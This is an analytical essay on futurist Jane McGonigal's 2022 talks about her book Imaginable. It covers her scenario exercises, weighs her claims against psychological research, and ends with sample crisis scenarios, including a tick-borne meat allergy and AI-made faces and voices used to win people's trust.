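# Jane McGonigal's talks on imagining unthinkable futures

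## The 2022 talks and the claim that no future is unthinkable

Jane McGonigal, an American game designer and futurist, directs games research and development at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in Palo Alto, California. In March 2022 Spiegel & Grau published her book *Imaginable*, a guide to picturing future crises and opportunities, and she spent the following months explaining it on podcasts and on stage. In those talks she mainly argued that few crises are unthinkable, and that people cope better with a crisis if they have already imagined it in detail.

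McGonigal came to futures work from games. She took a degree in English at Fordham in 1999 and, according to Fordham, a doctorate in performance studies at Berkeley in 2006. She told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast *Mindscape* that during her doctorate she noticed players in online forums asking for real problems to solve, and she set out to invent games that would supply them. She became known for alternate reality games, which people play through websites, messages and real places rather than on a console. By 2022 she had written two bestsellers on games, *Reality Is Broken* and *SuperBetter*. She also created "How to Think Like a Futurist", which Coursera describes as a set of workshops at Stanford's Continuing Studies programme.

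McGonigal uses *scenario* to mean a short description of a possible future, usually about ten years away, that people try to imagine living in. In a *social simulation*, a large crowd imagines the same scenario at once. She told the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2022), in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, that her team builds a fictional social network from the future, where players spend days or weeks posting messages, photos and videos about what they would feel and do in that future. The organisers keep adding news, every hour in a two-day game and perhaps once a week in a long one. As she told Carroll, they also appoint some players as "griefers", whose job is to wreck or twist the solutions that others propose. Afterwards, researchers sort the stories by theme and interview players who did something odd.

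McGonigal told Carroll that she uses people, even though epidemiologists have computer models, because a modeller has to assume how people will behave, and those assumptions are the weak part. A model that assumes everyone who tests positive stays home will miss the people who go to church anyway, or who go to work because nobody is paying them to stay away. Her two best-known simulations, from 2008 and 2010, both included a respiratory pandemic.

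### The talks, and the Long Now Foundation

The main appearances, in order of release or event date:

- 18 March 2022: the transcript of episode 579 of *The Tim Ferriss Show*, a long podcast interview with Ferriss.
- 24 March 2022: Barnes & Noble's *Poured Over*, a podcast interview with Miwa Messer, 39 minutes long according to Metacast's *Jane McGonigal on IMAGINABLE* (2022).
- 30 March 2022: the Commonwealth Club's *Jane McGonigal* (2022), subtitled "How to See the Future Coming", a live conversation with Roy Bahat, head of the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, at the club's INFORUM.
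- 4 April 2022: Mindscape's *Jane McGonigal on How to Imagine the Future*, episode 191 of Carroll's podcast, a little over eighty minutes.
- April 2022: How To Academy's *How to Imagine the Unimaginable* (2022), a 63-minute video conversation with Hannah MacInnes.
- 30 June 2022: TED's *How to predict the future with Jane McGonigal* (2022), about 43 minutes, on the podcast *The TED Interview*.
- 13 July 2022: Standard Industries' *David Millstone and Jane McGonigal on Imagining the Future* (2022), a conversation in the company's speaker series.
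- 17 March 2025: the podcast release of a short TED talk by McGonigal (2025), in *How to see the future coming — and prepare for it*, with the same complaint about the word "unthinkable" and three scenarios to practise on.

McGonigal's listed appearances at the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, came more than eleven years before the book. On 16 October 2010, the Foundation held a six-hour relay at the Contemporary Jewish Museum, in which nineteen speakers held nineteen unscripted conversations of nineteen minutes each. According to Long Now's *Long Conversation 02010* (2010), McGonigal first talked with Tiffany Shlain about connectedness and "gamefullness", among other things. In the closing conversation, she and Stewart Brand, the Foundation's co-founder, discussed the origins of New Games, how to get more people designing games, and a worldwide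 game that would last a thousand years.

Those two conversations are her only entries in Long Now's *Seminar List View*, which runs to October 2024. She does not appear in Long Now's newer listing, which continues into 2025. There is no sign of a solo Long Now seminar from the *Imaginable* period. "How to See the Future Coming" was a Commonwealth Club event.

### What "unthinkable" can mean

In KQED's *Harnessing the Power of Future-forecasting to Help Invent a Better World*, McGonigal explained that she wrote the book because she could no longer stand headlines that called the pandemic and extreme weather "unimaginable". Forecasters had long predicted much of it, but people had not wanted to think about it because it is stressful, or had lacked the information and tools to picture it vividly.

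McGonigal also gave counts for these words in a live interview with Alta, a Californian magazine: over two years of the pandemic, 2.5 million English-language news stories used "unimaginable" and 3 million used "unthinkable". Without a count for the years before 2020, these figures cannot show a rise. They also combine two uses of the words, as statements about foresight and as stock expressions of horror. A reporter who writes of "unimaginable grief" does not mean that nobody had predicted the deaths.

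Set out in steps, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. News reports called the pandemic and other recent crises unthinkable.
2. Experts had warned of them beforehand.
3. Whatever an expert has warned of, somebody has thought of.
4. So these crises were thinkable, and the people they surprised had been unwilling or unequipped to think about them.
5. So no future is unthinkable.

The first half of step 4 is hard to dispute, but the second half leaves out a third possibility, that nobody had passed the warning on. Step 5 goes well beyond step 4 because it generalizes from a few crises that experts had listed to every possible crisis.

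An event may be called "unthinkable" because nobody foresaw it, because people foresaw it but judged it unlikely, or because they foresaw it and preferred not to think about it. Some people had plainly foreseen a pandemic. McGonigal told Ferriss that public health specialists know pandemics are coming before they hit, and that a big source for her own scenarios was the World Economic Forum's survey of global threats. She claimed no special gift and said one only had to pay attention and trust some expertise.

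That leaves low odds and avoidance, and McGonigal's explanation to KQED is mostly about avoidance. But of the people the pandemic surprised, some had presumably pushed the thought away, some had heard epidemiologists' warnings and put the chance near zero, and some had never heard the warnings, so the idea was new to them. The first group would need reassurance, the second better numbers, and the third simply to be told. McGonigal cites no survey to Ferriss, Carroll or KQED showing how large each group was, so avoidance is a plausible explanation for many people but unproven as a general one.

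When Carroll asked what her simulations had missed, McGonigal described an event that was hard to foresee, which tests the argument. Her team had expected misinformation, but not that people in power would play the danger down, or that large numbers of people would carry on with everyday life as though nothing had happened, which she called a "global shrug". She could not recall the designers or players raising the idea, and she did not know of anyone who had predicted it.

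This case does not fit her explanation well. The two large simulations drew about 8,000 and 20,000 players. They had volunteered to think about a pandemic, so they were hardly avoiding the subject, and they had the tools she thinks most people lack. The format is a more likely cause. Organisers open a scenario by telling everyone that the crisis is real, and McGonigal recalled that players accepted this and played on that basis. People who would have dismissed a real pandemic also have little reason to join a six-week game about one.

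The argument covers crises that specialists foresaw and the public ignored, discounted or never heard about, but not those that nobody in the room thought of. A weaker version survives, which McGonigal put as advice on *Poured Over*, as Barnes & Noble quotes her: "We should call no future unthinkable and no future unimaginable." People can picture a president or prime minister dismissing a threat, but somebody has to suggest it first. McGonigal more or less grants this. She told Carroll to assume that surprises will continue and to feed each one into the next scenario. She had recently attended the Planetary Defense Conference, where scientists and officials rehearse the approach of an asteroid, and found them adding leaders who tell the public not to worry to the exercise.

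### Normalcy bias, future shock and Dator's law

McGonigal uses the term *normalcy bias* for people who hear a warning and discount it because they expect the future to resemble the present, and so underrate the risk of disruption. She told Alta that when disruption comes, an unprepared imagination leads to shock, freezing and denial, and that she thought most people had spent a good part of 2020 freezing or denying.

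Expecting tomorrow to be like today is usually correct, which is why the habit is hard to shake. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any given year. Someone who expects none next year will be right 98 times in 100. But the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 45 per cent over thirty, so the same expectation is much less reliable over those periods. It becomes a bias when a person applies short-run odds to the long run, or gives disruption less weight than the evidence warrants. This is also a fair argument for McGonigal's ten-year scenarios, because a decade is long enough for small yearly risks to add up.

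*Future Shock*, the 1970 book by the American writer Alvin Toffler, describes what happens to people who meet such a change unprepared. (McGonigal gave the year as 1968 when she spoke to Ferriss.) Toffler argued that too much change in too short a time affects a society like a trauma. In the introduction to *Imaginable*, McGonigal (2022) writes that people in this state are disoriented, that their strategies for staying healthy and successful stop working, and that they struggle to grasp what is happening or why. She thinks the upheavals of the 2020s are worse than those of the late 1960s, when Toffler was writing.

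His remedy was practice, and McGonigal told Ferriss that Toffler imagined whole generations meeting in clubs to learn the skills of the coming years, as a rite of passage like getting a driver's licence. Clubs never formed on that scale, though the Institute's Scenario Club, which had 850 members in spring 2022, is a small attempt at one.

Future shock and normalcy bias are different problems, though they are easy to confuse. Normalcy bias is an error of expectation, made before anything has happened. Toffler's shock comes from the amount and speed of change, so even a person who had seen everything coming would presumably still feel some of it. Imagining a crisis beforehand should help a good deal if most of the harm comes from surprise, but much less if it comes from losses that foresight doesn't reverse, such as a closed school or a lost job.

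McGonigal also draws on Dator's law, futurist Jim Dator's maxim that any useful statement about the future should at first seem ridiculous. The reasoning is that people learn nothing new from a forecast everybody already accepts, while a forecast of real change will conflict with their expectation that things stay as they are. The maxim is a good check on one's own complacency, but seeming ridiculous doesn't show that a forecast is useful, because most ridiculous statements about the future are ridiculous for good reason.

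Whether a scenario seems ridiculous also depends on who is judging it. McGonigal told Ferriss that she was not sure anything in her early scenarios had been all that crazy, given how much came from published lists of risks. A world with closed schools and compulsory isolation might have sounded absurd to most players in 2010, but it was a working assumption for epidemiologists. On that reading, the ridiculousness in Dator's law reflects the gap between what specialists expect and what everyone else expects.

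### Predicting and preparing

McGonigal is firm that accuracy is not the aim. In the introduction to *Imaginable*, she quotes Toffler's maxim that being imaginative and insightful matters more than being entirely right. She argues that being right about the future means making your best guess and waiting for it to come true, but if the most likely future is a catastrophe, it is better to prove yourself wrong.

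McGonigal contrasted her approach with superforecasting when she spoke with Ferriss. Superforecasters try to answer narrow, checkable questions, such as what the price of oil will be on a given date a year ahead or how many troops a country will send into a conflict. She asked what the point of being right was, apart from feeling smart, and allowed that it might help you protect or prepare yourself. That is a large exception, since she recommends preparing. Her own method is to stretch the imagination to see what is possible, look for clues about which possibilities are plausible, which is a rough kind of forecasting, and then act to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less so.

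This is in some tension with how McGonigal and her hosts present the work. Ferriss billed the episode as the story of how she predicted COVID in 2010, and she said she was proud of having foreseen certain changes accurately. If the resemblance between her scenarios and 2020 is evidence for the method, then the shrug they missed is evidence against it. Otherwise, the case for the method should rest on whether the players were better off.

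Still, much preparation requires little prediction. At the end of the *Mindscape* interview, Carroll asked McGonigal what she keeps in her earthquake kit, and she said lots of water and some flashlights. People can store water without knowing when the next earthquake will happen, and the same water is useful in a storm or a power cut. Other precautions are useful in only one future. McGonigal suggested to Ferriss that people might eat less meat now so that they would suffer less if a tick-borne meat allergy spread. That requires a daily sacrifice and, as preparation for the allergy, helps only if the allergy spreads, so anyone deciding whether to do it has to consider how likely that is.

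## Urgent optimism and the exercises meant to build it

At the end of his interview with McGonigal, Ferriss begged listeners to buy a few hundred dollars' worth of backup water, because he kept seeing people sit through one "hundred-year" storm and then fail to prepare for the next. McGonigal tries to overcome this inertia by changing how people feel about the future before telling them what to buy. She calls the mindset she wants them to have *urgent optimism*.

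McGonigal told Ferriss that she first noticed urgent optimism in people who often play video games. Players make choices, the game world changes, they get better, and eventually they come to expect that effort will work. She wants people to feel the same way about the future of food or democracy. The blog post *You have the agency and ability to create the world* (2022) reproduces her definition from the book, in which urgent optimists do not lie awake worrying but are "leaping out of bed in the morning with a fire in your pants".

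### The three parts

In a summary of *Imaginable* for the Next Big Idea Club, McGonigal divides urgent optimism into mental flexibility, realistic hope and future power.

Mental flexibility is the ability to recognise that anything can become different, including things that seem impossible to change. Imagine the owner of a driving school who knows the threats to her trade, sees good things coming too, and has the energy to retrain her whole staff. If it never crosses her mind that teenagers might stop wanting licences, all that hope and energy will go into a better driving school. (McGonigal told the podcaster Guy Kawasaki that most young people now put off getting a licence, mainly because driving makes them anxious.)

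Realistic hope means knowing which threats deserve worry and which new ideas, technologies and movements deserve excitement. Ferriss comes close to having the other two parts without this one. He told McGonigal that he saw COVID coming "from a mile away" and made good decisions early, but that he almost always imagines scenarios going badly and would sometimes like a rest from it. She suggested that he was stopping before the process starts to feel good.

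Future power is the feeling that you can affect the future by acting now, and McGonigal's test for it is whether you can list things to do today. Someone may read widely about extreme heat, accept that it could transform where people live, and follow the promising responses as closely as the dangers, yet still lack future power because they leave the whole matter to governments.

McGonigal gave Ferriss a quick way to measure urgent optimism. A person picks a topic, such as college education, and thinks about the next ten years. They rate from 1 to 10 how much they expect it to change, then whether they are mostly worried (1) or mostly excited (10), then how much influence they personally have over the change. They can use low scores to choose which habit to practise, although McGonigal would tell anyone who scores 10 for excitement to read about the risks.

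The first rating is an odd measure of flexibility, because someone who gives the future of funerals a 2 may have thought hard about it and be right. The third measures how much influence people believe they have, and they may be wrong. The Institute for the Future tells prospective members of its Urgent Optimists club that they can "measurably increase" their urgent optimism. If it uses these ratings as the measure, a rise would show that members feel more influential, but not that they are.

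### Optimism, forecasts and the Stoics

McGonigal told Ferriss that urgent optimism does not require believing that things will turn out well, as ordinary optimism does, or even imagining better futures. She said people often develop it by thinking about the next disaster. Farsight's *Hope, the pillar that holds up the world* describes a scheme by the Norwegian psychologist Per Espen Stoknes that helps clarify the difference. Passive optimists expect a good outcome to arrive by itself and active optimists expect to bring it about, but both think it likely. Active sceptics are realistic about the threat and get to work anyway.

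Most of what McGonigal says puts her with the active sceptics. But she also described urgent optimism to Ferriss as knowing "for sure" that you can do things today that will improve the future, which sounds more like active optimism. The two views are consistent if the improvement may be small, just as a voter can be sure that her ballot will be counted and still expect her candidate to lose.

Confidence in a forecast is also different from feeling ready for what it predicts. An epidemiologist may be certain that a pandemic is coming and still feel helpless, and someone with no idea of the odds may feel ready for one.

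Ferriss also brought up the Stoic exercise of *premeditatio malorum*, picturing misfortunes before they happen. Seneca recommended it partly because he thought unexpected blows hurt most, which is close to McGonigal's view. The Stoics separated what is up to us, chiefly our own judgements, from what is not, so a Stoic who pictures exile is practising how to bear it. McGonigal's aim is more ambitious and more open to disappointment, because she wants the person picturing exile to go on and ask who makes the border rules and how to change them.

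### Episodic future thinking

The basic exercise is *episodic future thinking*, the psychologists' term for imagining a specific future event vividly, as if living through it. In the book excerpt *Mental time travel is a great decision-making tool*, McGonigal (2022) first asks readers to spend thirty seconds imagining waking up tomorrow, including which room they are in, what wakes them, who is there, what mood they are in and what they do first. They then imagine a morning a year from now and another ten years from now, keeping to what they think is really possible for them. Tomorrow is easy to imagine because memory supplies nearly every detail, but for the morning ten years away, readers have to decide on the missing details themselves.

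McGonigal describes three kinds of mental work in imagining a future. The first is building the scene, for which the hippocampus, a region central to memory, retrieves and recombines bits of past experience. The second is looking for opportunities, which means working out what you would want in that scene and how you would get it. The third is having feelings about the scene, from which she thinks you can tell whether you want this future and whether to do anything about it now. A reader's notes on *Imaginable* (2023) list another step after building the scene, which is to decide what is true in this world that is not true today.

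McGonigal wants people to imagine the future in great detail. She has them write for five minutes as if keeping a diary in the future, preferably by hand so that they don't edit, and then count the details. A blue truck counts as one, and so does a song on the radio or a pain in the knee. It doesn't matter whether the truck is blue or red. She told Carroll that someone who finishes with five details can take another five minutes and aim for fifteen.

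The feelings are a less reliable guide than she suggests. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2005) reviews many experiments in which people overestimated how strongly and for how long future events would affect them, partly because they pictured the event and forgot about the rest of their lives. A vivid five-minute scene of a disaster seems likely to lead to the same mistake, though it may still reveal what a person cares about. McGonigal told Carroll about a player who wrote several such entries, noticed that her husband was in none of them, and filed for divorce.

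### Why ten years

McGonigal uses a ten-year horizon partly because a decade is long enough for a technology to spread or a social movement to win. She also has psychological reasons. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Craft of Forecasting Our Possible Futures*, she said that people resist the idea of big changes happening now but relax when the date is ten years off. They also aim higher. She tells people to open a digital calendar, go forward ten years, and enter something they would be excited to do and ideally cannot do today. She told Carroll that people plan what is feasible for next week, but fill a blank day in ten years with what matters most to them.

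She also believes that imagining the distant future makes people less self-centred. In an experiment she described to Kawasaki, people trace a letter C in the air in front of their foreheads. Some draw it so that it reads correctly to themselves, others to someone facing them. She said that people who had just imagined a walk on the beach in ten years' time tended to draw it for the person facing them. She added that the test is not diagnostic.

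Setting a crisis ten years away makes it more comfortable to think about, but may also make it easier to put off. By McGonigal's own account, people stop caring properly about their future selves at that distance.

### The future self as a stranger

McGonigal told KQED that the brain reacts to the future self "as if they were a stranger", and she uses this to explain why people put off saving, exercise and voting. In an earlier interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, she called this reaction a "weird glitch" in which the brain region that normally handles thoughts about oneself powers down.

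She credited the research to UCLA, but the best-known early study came from Stanford. Its lead author, now known as Hal Hershfield, later moved to UCLA. In *Saving for the Future Self* (2009), Hal Ersner-Hershfield, Elliott Wimmer and Brian Knutson scanned volunteers' brains while they judged how well various adjectives described themselves now, themselves in ten years, and another person. An area at the front of the brain that responds to thoughts about oneself was more active for the present self than for the future one. A week later, the volunteers with the largest difference in activity were the least willing to wait for a larger sum of money. In *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Intertemporal Choice* (2011), Jason Mitchell and colleagues found much the same pattern when people predicted how much they would enjoy things now and in the future.

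The difference in activity has turned up in more than one laboratory, in small samples. Calling the future self a "stranger" is an interpretation of that difference, since weaker activity in one region does not establish that the brain regards the future self as someone else. McGonigal goes further when she tells Kawasaki that the brain sometimes acts as though the future self were a person we really dislike, although neither study measured dislike.

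Later work offers a milder reading. *Temporal Self-Compression* (Brietzke and Meyer, 2021) found that the further people's past or future selves are from the present, the less people distinguish between them. If the problem is that distant selves seem indistinct, adding detail is a sensible remedy, and McGonigal's advice may be better than her explanation of it.

There is also some direct support for the remedy. In *Episodic Future Thinking Reduces Reward Delay Discounting*, Jan Peters and Christian Büchel (2010) offered people a choice between money now and more money later. Participants were more willing to wait when the later offer came with a reminder of something they had planned for around that date. However, those were real plans only months away, unlike an imagined morning in 2032.

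### Signals of change

People can only build a future scene from what is already in their memory, so McGonigal has them collect *signals of change*, which are real, present-day examples that make a different future more plausible. The examples she gave KQED were a "No Drone Zone" sign in a park and a Berkeley restaurant with no prices on the menu, where customers paid what they could.

To collect signals, McGonigal suggests choosing a day (she likes Fridays), typing "future of" and a subject into a news search, and looking for something you did not know. Adding words such as "weird", "experiment" or "unintended" to the search helps. She then suggests asking what is driving the signal, what the world would be like if it became common, and whether that makes you hopeful or worried. Students on her Stanford course had to bring two signals to class, according to the syllabus, *How to Think Like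 a Futurist* (McGonigal, 2016).

A signal shows that something can happen, but not whether it will spread. The American bakery chain Panera began opening pay-what-you-can cafés in 2010, which would have made a good signal at the time, but it had closed the last of them by 2019. Somebody who collects a new signal every Friday and never goes back to the old ones won't learn how often such changes die out. Using an occasional Friday to check what became of last year's signals would fix that.

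### Flipping a fact

The flipping game is for finding futures that nobody would think to search for. The instructions are in the Institute for the Future's *100 ways anything can be different in the future* (2021):

1. Pick a topic.
2. List up to 100 things that are generally true about it today. Dull facts are fine, and 20 or 30 will do.
3. Rewrite each one as its opposite, or as some alternative, ten years from now.
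4. Explain how the new fact came about, using trends that already exist. If you are stuck, search for the flipped fact online.
5. Ask which of these futures you would most like to wake up in, which you would most like to avoid, and what you could do today about both.

McGonigal's standard topic is shoes. *Booksellers Time Travel to 2032, Return Before Lunch* (Publishers Weekly, 2022) reports that she also used it when she taught the game to booksellers in March 2022. One of the facts is that people take their shoes off to sleep, and the flipped version is that in ten years many people sleep with their shoes on. McGonigal told Kawasaki that she had worked with shoe companies since 2008 and for a long time had no good explanation for why people would do this. Then her part of California began to have wildfire alerts, and a Red Cross evacuation expert advised her to sleep in her shoes, because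 foot injuries are the most common injury in evacuations and people lose time looking for footwear. That advice is the signal, and more frequent extreme weather is the driver behind it.

In this imagined future, you and your children go to bed dressed, and nobody sleeps well. Most people would want to avoid it, but some of the measures that would prevent it, such as burying power lines so they stop starting fires, are political and slow. A person can still put a pair of sturdy shoes beside the bed tonight. That is a modest result for such an indirect method, but the shoes would be useful in an earthquake as well as a fire.

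The same example shows a weakness in the rules. McGonigal kept looking until she found a reason the flipped fact might come true, and an inventive person with a search engine can do that for nearly anything. The rules don't tell players to look equally hard for reasons it won't, or to discard any flipped facts. That is fine for loosening up the imagination, but a list used to choose what to prepare for also needs sorting by likelihood and cost.

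In a shorter version, you start with five facts about your own life and flip them. In the book, McGonigal's flipped self is British, has three daughters and manages a doughnut shop.

### Positive and shadow imagination

*Positive imagination* is McGonigal's term for picturing what could go well in a future, and *shadow imagination* for picturing what could go wrong. The exercise is to use each to check the other. She told Carroll that she is excited by the possibility of brain implants that cure severe depression, so she makes herself ask who could afford them and what an authoritarian government might do with them. With a grim subject she works the other way. The war in Ukraine filled her with dread, but she saw neighbouring countries opening their homes to refugees and asked how that might lead to a better welcome for people fleeing extreme heat. (She noted that racism played a part in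 who was welcomed.)

McGonigal recommends that people who tend to be gloomy search the news for "solution to" and the name of the problem, or start a group chat in which friends send each other one hopeful signal a week.

### From mindset to action

McGonigal expects all this to change what people do. Picturing a future in detail makes it seem possible, which stirs hope and worry. Those feelings, together with a belief in their own influence, lead people to act, and their actions make the future better or at least make them readier for it.

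The first link in McGonigal's argument, that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, holds except when the event is hard to picture. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) reports an experiment in which students imagined catching an illness. When the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, the students thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, they thought it less likely. This is good evidence for McGonigal's insistence on detail, but it also means that a person who tries to imagine a strange future and fails may become more complacent. Neither result depended on the true odds, so vivid imagining can make people overrate a remote danger as easily as it can correct normalcy bias.

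The most serious opposition to the argument concerns feelings. Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University, has spent decades studying how pleasant thoughts about the future affect effort. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (2002), she and Doris Mayer followed graduates looking for work, students with a crush, students facing an exam and patients awaiting hip surgery. People who *expected* to succeed, judging by their past experience, tried harder and did better, while those who had rosy *fantasies* about success did worse. The graduates who daydreamed most about a good job sent out fewer applications and received fewer offers.

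Those were correlations, and people who are already idle may daydream more. So Heather Barry Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive Fantasies about Idealized Futures Sap Energy*, assigned people to fantasise or not. The fantasisers had less energy afterwards, as measured in one experiment by blood pressure. Oettingen thinks this is probably because a pleasant fantasy lets people enjoy success in their heads, which leaves them less reason to pursue it.

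McGonigal guards against this. She writes in the excerpt that episodic future thinking is not a daydream in which problems magically disappear, and many of her scenarios are frightening, so Oettingen's results do not apply to them directly. In the calendar exercise, however, people choose the most exciting thing they could be doing in ten years without having to say how they would get there, which is very close to the kind of fantasy that lowered effort.

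Shadow imagination partly solves the problem. Baumeister, Vohs and Oettingen (2016), in *Pragmatic Prospection*, count defensive pessimism, the habit of expecting the worst and preparing for it, among the strategies that help people respond well to outcomes they fear. Fordham University quotes McGonigal's stronger claim that the more vividly we imagine the worst case, the more motivated we are to prevent it. Research on health warnings supports this claim only when people also believe they can act on the threat. Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, found that strong fear combined with a strong sense of being able to respond changed behaviour most, while strong fear without that sense tended to make people defensive. McGonigal's pairing of threats with future power looks well chosen by that standard.

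But Oettingen's own remedy is more specific than imagining bad outcomes alongside good ones. In *mental contrasting*, a person pictures the wish fulfilled and then the main obstacle standing in the way. Shadow imagination is mostly about what might go wrong in the future world, such as a backlash against migrants. For someone who wants their town to welcome migrants, the obstacle in Oettingen's sense would be that they have never been to a council meeting. Adding this kind of obstacle to McGonigal's exercises would be easy and would improve them.

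Oettingen, Hyeon-ju Pak and Karoline Schnetter (2001), in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, found that mental contrasting strengthened people's commitment when they expected to succeed and weakened it when they did not. This helps people choose a career, since it steers them away from hopeless wishes. But one person can reasonably expect to make very little difference to a pandemic or a warming climate, and an honest look at the obstacles might persuade that person to give up. McGonigal needs people to believe in their own influence before they look at the obstacles, so it matters whether that belief is true.

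### Feeling powerful and having power

The actions McGonigal recommends are deliberately tiny. She told the magazine Experience Life that future power is not about becoming a superhero, and that someone with five minutes could bookmark an article on affordable drones. She bought a cheap drone and taught her seven-year-old daughters to fly it. She also advised Ferriss's listeners to install an app that passes messages from phone to phone if the internet goes down. Ferriss pointed out that the app is useless unless people nearby have it too. McGonigal agreed and suggested spending another five minutes persuading somebody else to install it.

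That exchange illustrates the worry that a person may come away from these exercises feeling capable when the things that decide the outcome, such as other people's choices, money and law, have not changed. McGonigal told Ferriss about a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in which 56 per cent thought humanity was doomed. By her own account, the main reason they gave was that governments were failing to act on climate change, a problem that learning to fly a drone does not address.

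She came closest to replying when Kawasaki asked whether picturing himself surfing in ten years would make him eat fewer biscuits today. She said it might, but "this is not a magic pill", because a person also needs agency in the rest of life and somewhere to get fresh fruit. She also told him that people can spread ideas without being "in a position of power", even if only by writing a slogan on a T-shirt. When she was learning about drones, she made a point of finding out who sets the rules, from the federal aviation regulator to the local parks department, because she thinks future power depends on knowing that.

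In these replies, McGonigal concedes most of the objection. She claims that imagination helps people use the power they have and find out who holds the rest. This is a reasonable claim, but much weaker than the definition in her book, which refers to being able to "create the world you want to live in". She told Behavioral Scientist that after working for governments and technology companies, she now prefers to work with the public because she doubts that simulations of this kind can yet change policy or inform decisions.

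## The crises audiences are asked to imagine, and what is said about AI

Most of the scenarios McGonigal presents to the public start with something that worries experts. She told Behavioral Scientist that she reads what epidemiologists, public health officials and specialists in geopolitics or new technology expect to go wrong in the coming decades. She picks one risk, looks for signals of change that will make the details realistic, and imagines ten million people doing what ten people do today. For a scenario about geoengineering, she would check whether any existing conspiracy theory about it could become the next QAnon.

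McGonigal writes her scenarios like the opening of a video game: you wake up to a buzzing phone and an emergency alert from the government. In *Jane McGonigal How to See the Future and Be Ready for Anything*, a 2022 interview on The Jordan Harbinger Show podcast, the alert says that the internet and mobile networks will shut down in an hour for at least two weeks. Players write down what they would do in the first five minutes. Harbinger, the host, said he would go to the airport and book a flight to a country that still had internet. McGonigal wondered whether planes could take off without it and told him to look it up. The exercise is working when a player finds that an obvious answer like this depends on something they had never thought about.

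McGonigal's short TED talk, *How to see the future coming*, introduces three hypothetical scenarios in five minutes and 41 seconds to show how people can practise thinking creatively and anticipating new risks. Each scenario gets less than two minutes, whereas she normally wants people to spend five minutes writing about one.

A scenario also has to be enjoyable. McGonigal told Harbinger that hers are deliberately extreme, closer to a Hollywood blockbuster than a government report, because people will happily think about a threat if it is wild enough. One involves a national appeal for young men to donate sperm. A scenario may therefore be in the book because experts fear it or because it is fun to play with, and listeners can't tell which from her presentation. She thinks people should prepare for the meat allergy, but she told Ferriss that fake faces and voices were "still in the realm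 of play" and Harbinger that the ten-year winter will almost certainly not happen.

### A world allergic to meat

In this scenario, ticks have given one in ten people worldwide an allergy to meat. The condition, alpha-gal syndrome, is real. Bites from certain ticks, in the United States mainly the lone star tick, can make a person's immune system react to alpha-gal, a sugar found in most mammals but not in fish or birds. After that, beef, pork or gelatin can cause anything from hives to anaphylactic shock. Ferriss's mother has it, and the family once took her to an emergency room in Japan because of the gelatin in a dessert.

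McGonigal gave Ferriss several reasons to expect more cases. A warmer climate means more ticks, and people are building homes closer to forests. Researchers had found disease-bearing ticks in New York City's parks, and ticks were turning up on Californian beaches. She also said that in parts of the American Southeast, 33 per cent of people were already sensitive to alpha-gal.

That figure is easy to misread because many people who test positive for antibodies to alpha-gal eat meat without any trouble. McGonigal described people with the antibodies to Ferriss as at the beginning of the process. She went further with Harbinger, saying that if they kept eating red meat or were bitten again, one in three people would suddenly have "a deadly allergy". That would require nearly everyone with the antibodies to become ill. She also calls the scenario a tick-borne pandemic, but a tick has to bite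 each person who develops the allergy, so it could not spread nearly as fast as a respiratory virus. Doctors often miss the condition, so its true extent is hard to know.

McGonigal asks listeners to imagine waking up in this world, with the allergy in their family, workplace or school, and to look for what people are doing differently. Her sample diary entry begins with a phone call about lab results. A listener who runs a primary school kitchen in Georgia, for example, might imagine that her results came yesterday.

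On the first morning, she leaves her vitamins in the cupboard because the capsules are made of gelatin. She checks the toothpaste and toilet paper, since McGonigal says some brands of both contain animal products. Eggs are fine for breakfast. Her husband likes to barbecue at weekends, and in this scenario the smoke from grilling meat can set off a reaction, so they will have to discuss that and then talk to the neighbours.

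At work she has 400 pupils, about 40 of whom have the allergy. She can serve chicken, fish and beans, but she has to throw out the marshmallows. Reactions to alpha-gal usually start several hours after a meal, so a child who eats the wrong lunch may fall ill at home in the evening, and nobody will be sure that the school was to blame. She wants adrenaline injectors in the kitchen, but there has been a run on them. (McGonigal expects entrepreneurs to sell holsters for them, and influencers to sell long socks that go over your trousers.)

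The government then runs a campaign called "Meat Is Everywhere" to warn people about hidden animal products. Some people decide that the allergy is a hoax by the plant-based food industry, or the work of the Alpha Gals, a secret society of militant vegan feminists who want to lower men's testosterone. The cook, who changed her menu to keep children out of hospital, has to defend it at a meeting of angry parents.

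By this point, the listener has gone from imagining a tick bite to imagining a school meeting, which is the sort of consequence McGonigal wants people to find. She then turns to what they can do today, such as learning to use an injector or check themselves for ticks. She also suggests eating less meat, though the usual medical advice is mainly to avoid more bites.

Some of McGonigal's numbers are hard to believe. She told Ferriss that American emergency rooms might go from hundreds of thousands of visits a year for anaphylactic shock to tens of millions. If one in ten Americans had the allergy, that would be about 34 million people, and more than half of them would have to be rushed to hospital every year, even though people who know they have the allergy learn to avoid meat. But the school kitchen example doesn't depend on numbers this large, because one allergic pupil is enough to change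 the menu.

### Trust warfare

When Ferriss brought up the possibility of cult leaders created by AI, McGonigal described a technique she had seen in research. Software takes the face of a politician or cult leader and blends in a little of the face of someone you love, which it finds through your social media. Each viewer sees a slightly different face and finds it more trustworthy. She called this "trust warfare" because it hijacks the trust you already have in other people.

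She told Ferriss that researchers had done this only in studies, which she did not name, but that people were already promoting it for use in politics and marketing. She was "100 percent" sure it would happen. She asks listeners to imagine looking at a screen when they can no longer trust the faces they see, notice what they feel, and ask what could be done about it. With Harbinger, she also asked what good the same technology might do. The exercise should make people notice how they decide whom to believe. An obvious practical step is for a family to agree on a code word, which takes much less than five minutes.

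McGonigal suggested to Ferriss that people might turn to audio as fake video spread. When he objected that fake audio already existed, she replied that the recordings needed to train the technology existed only for people like podcasters. She told Harbinger that an AI might one day imitate her voice to phone her daughters with a political message or an advertisement, and that listeners had "at least a decade" to work on the problem.

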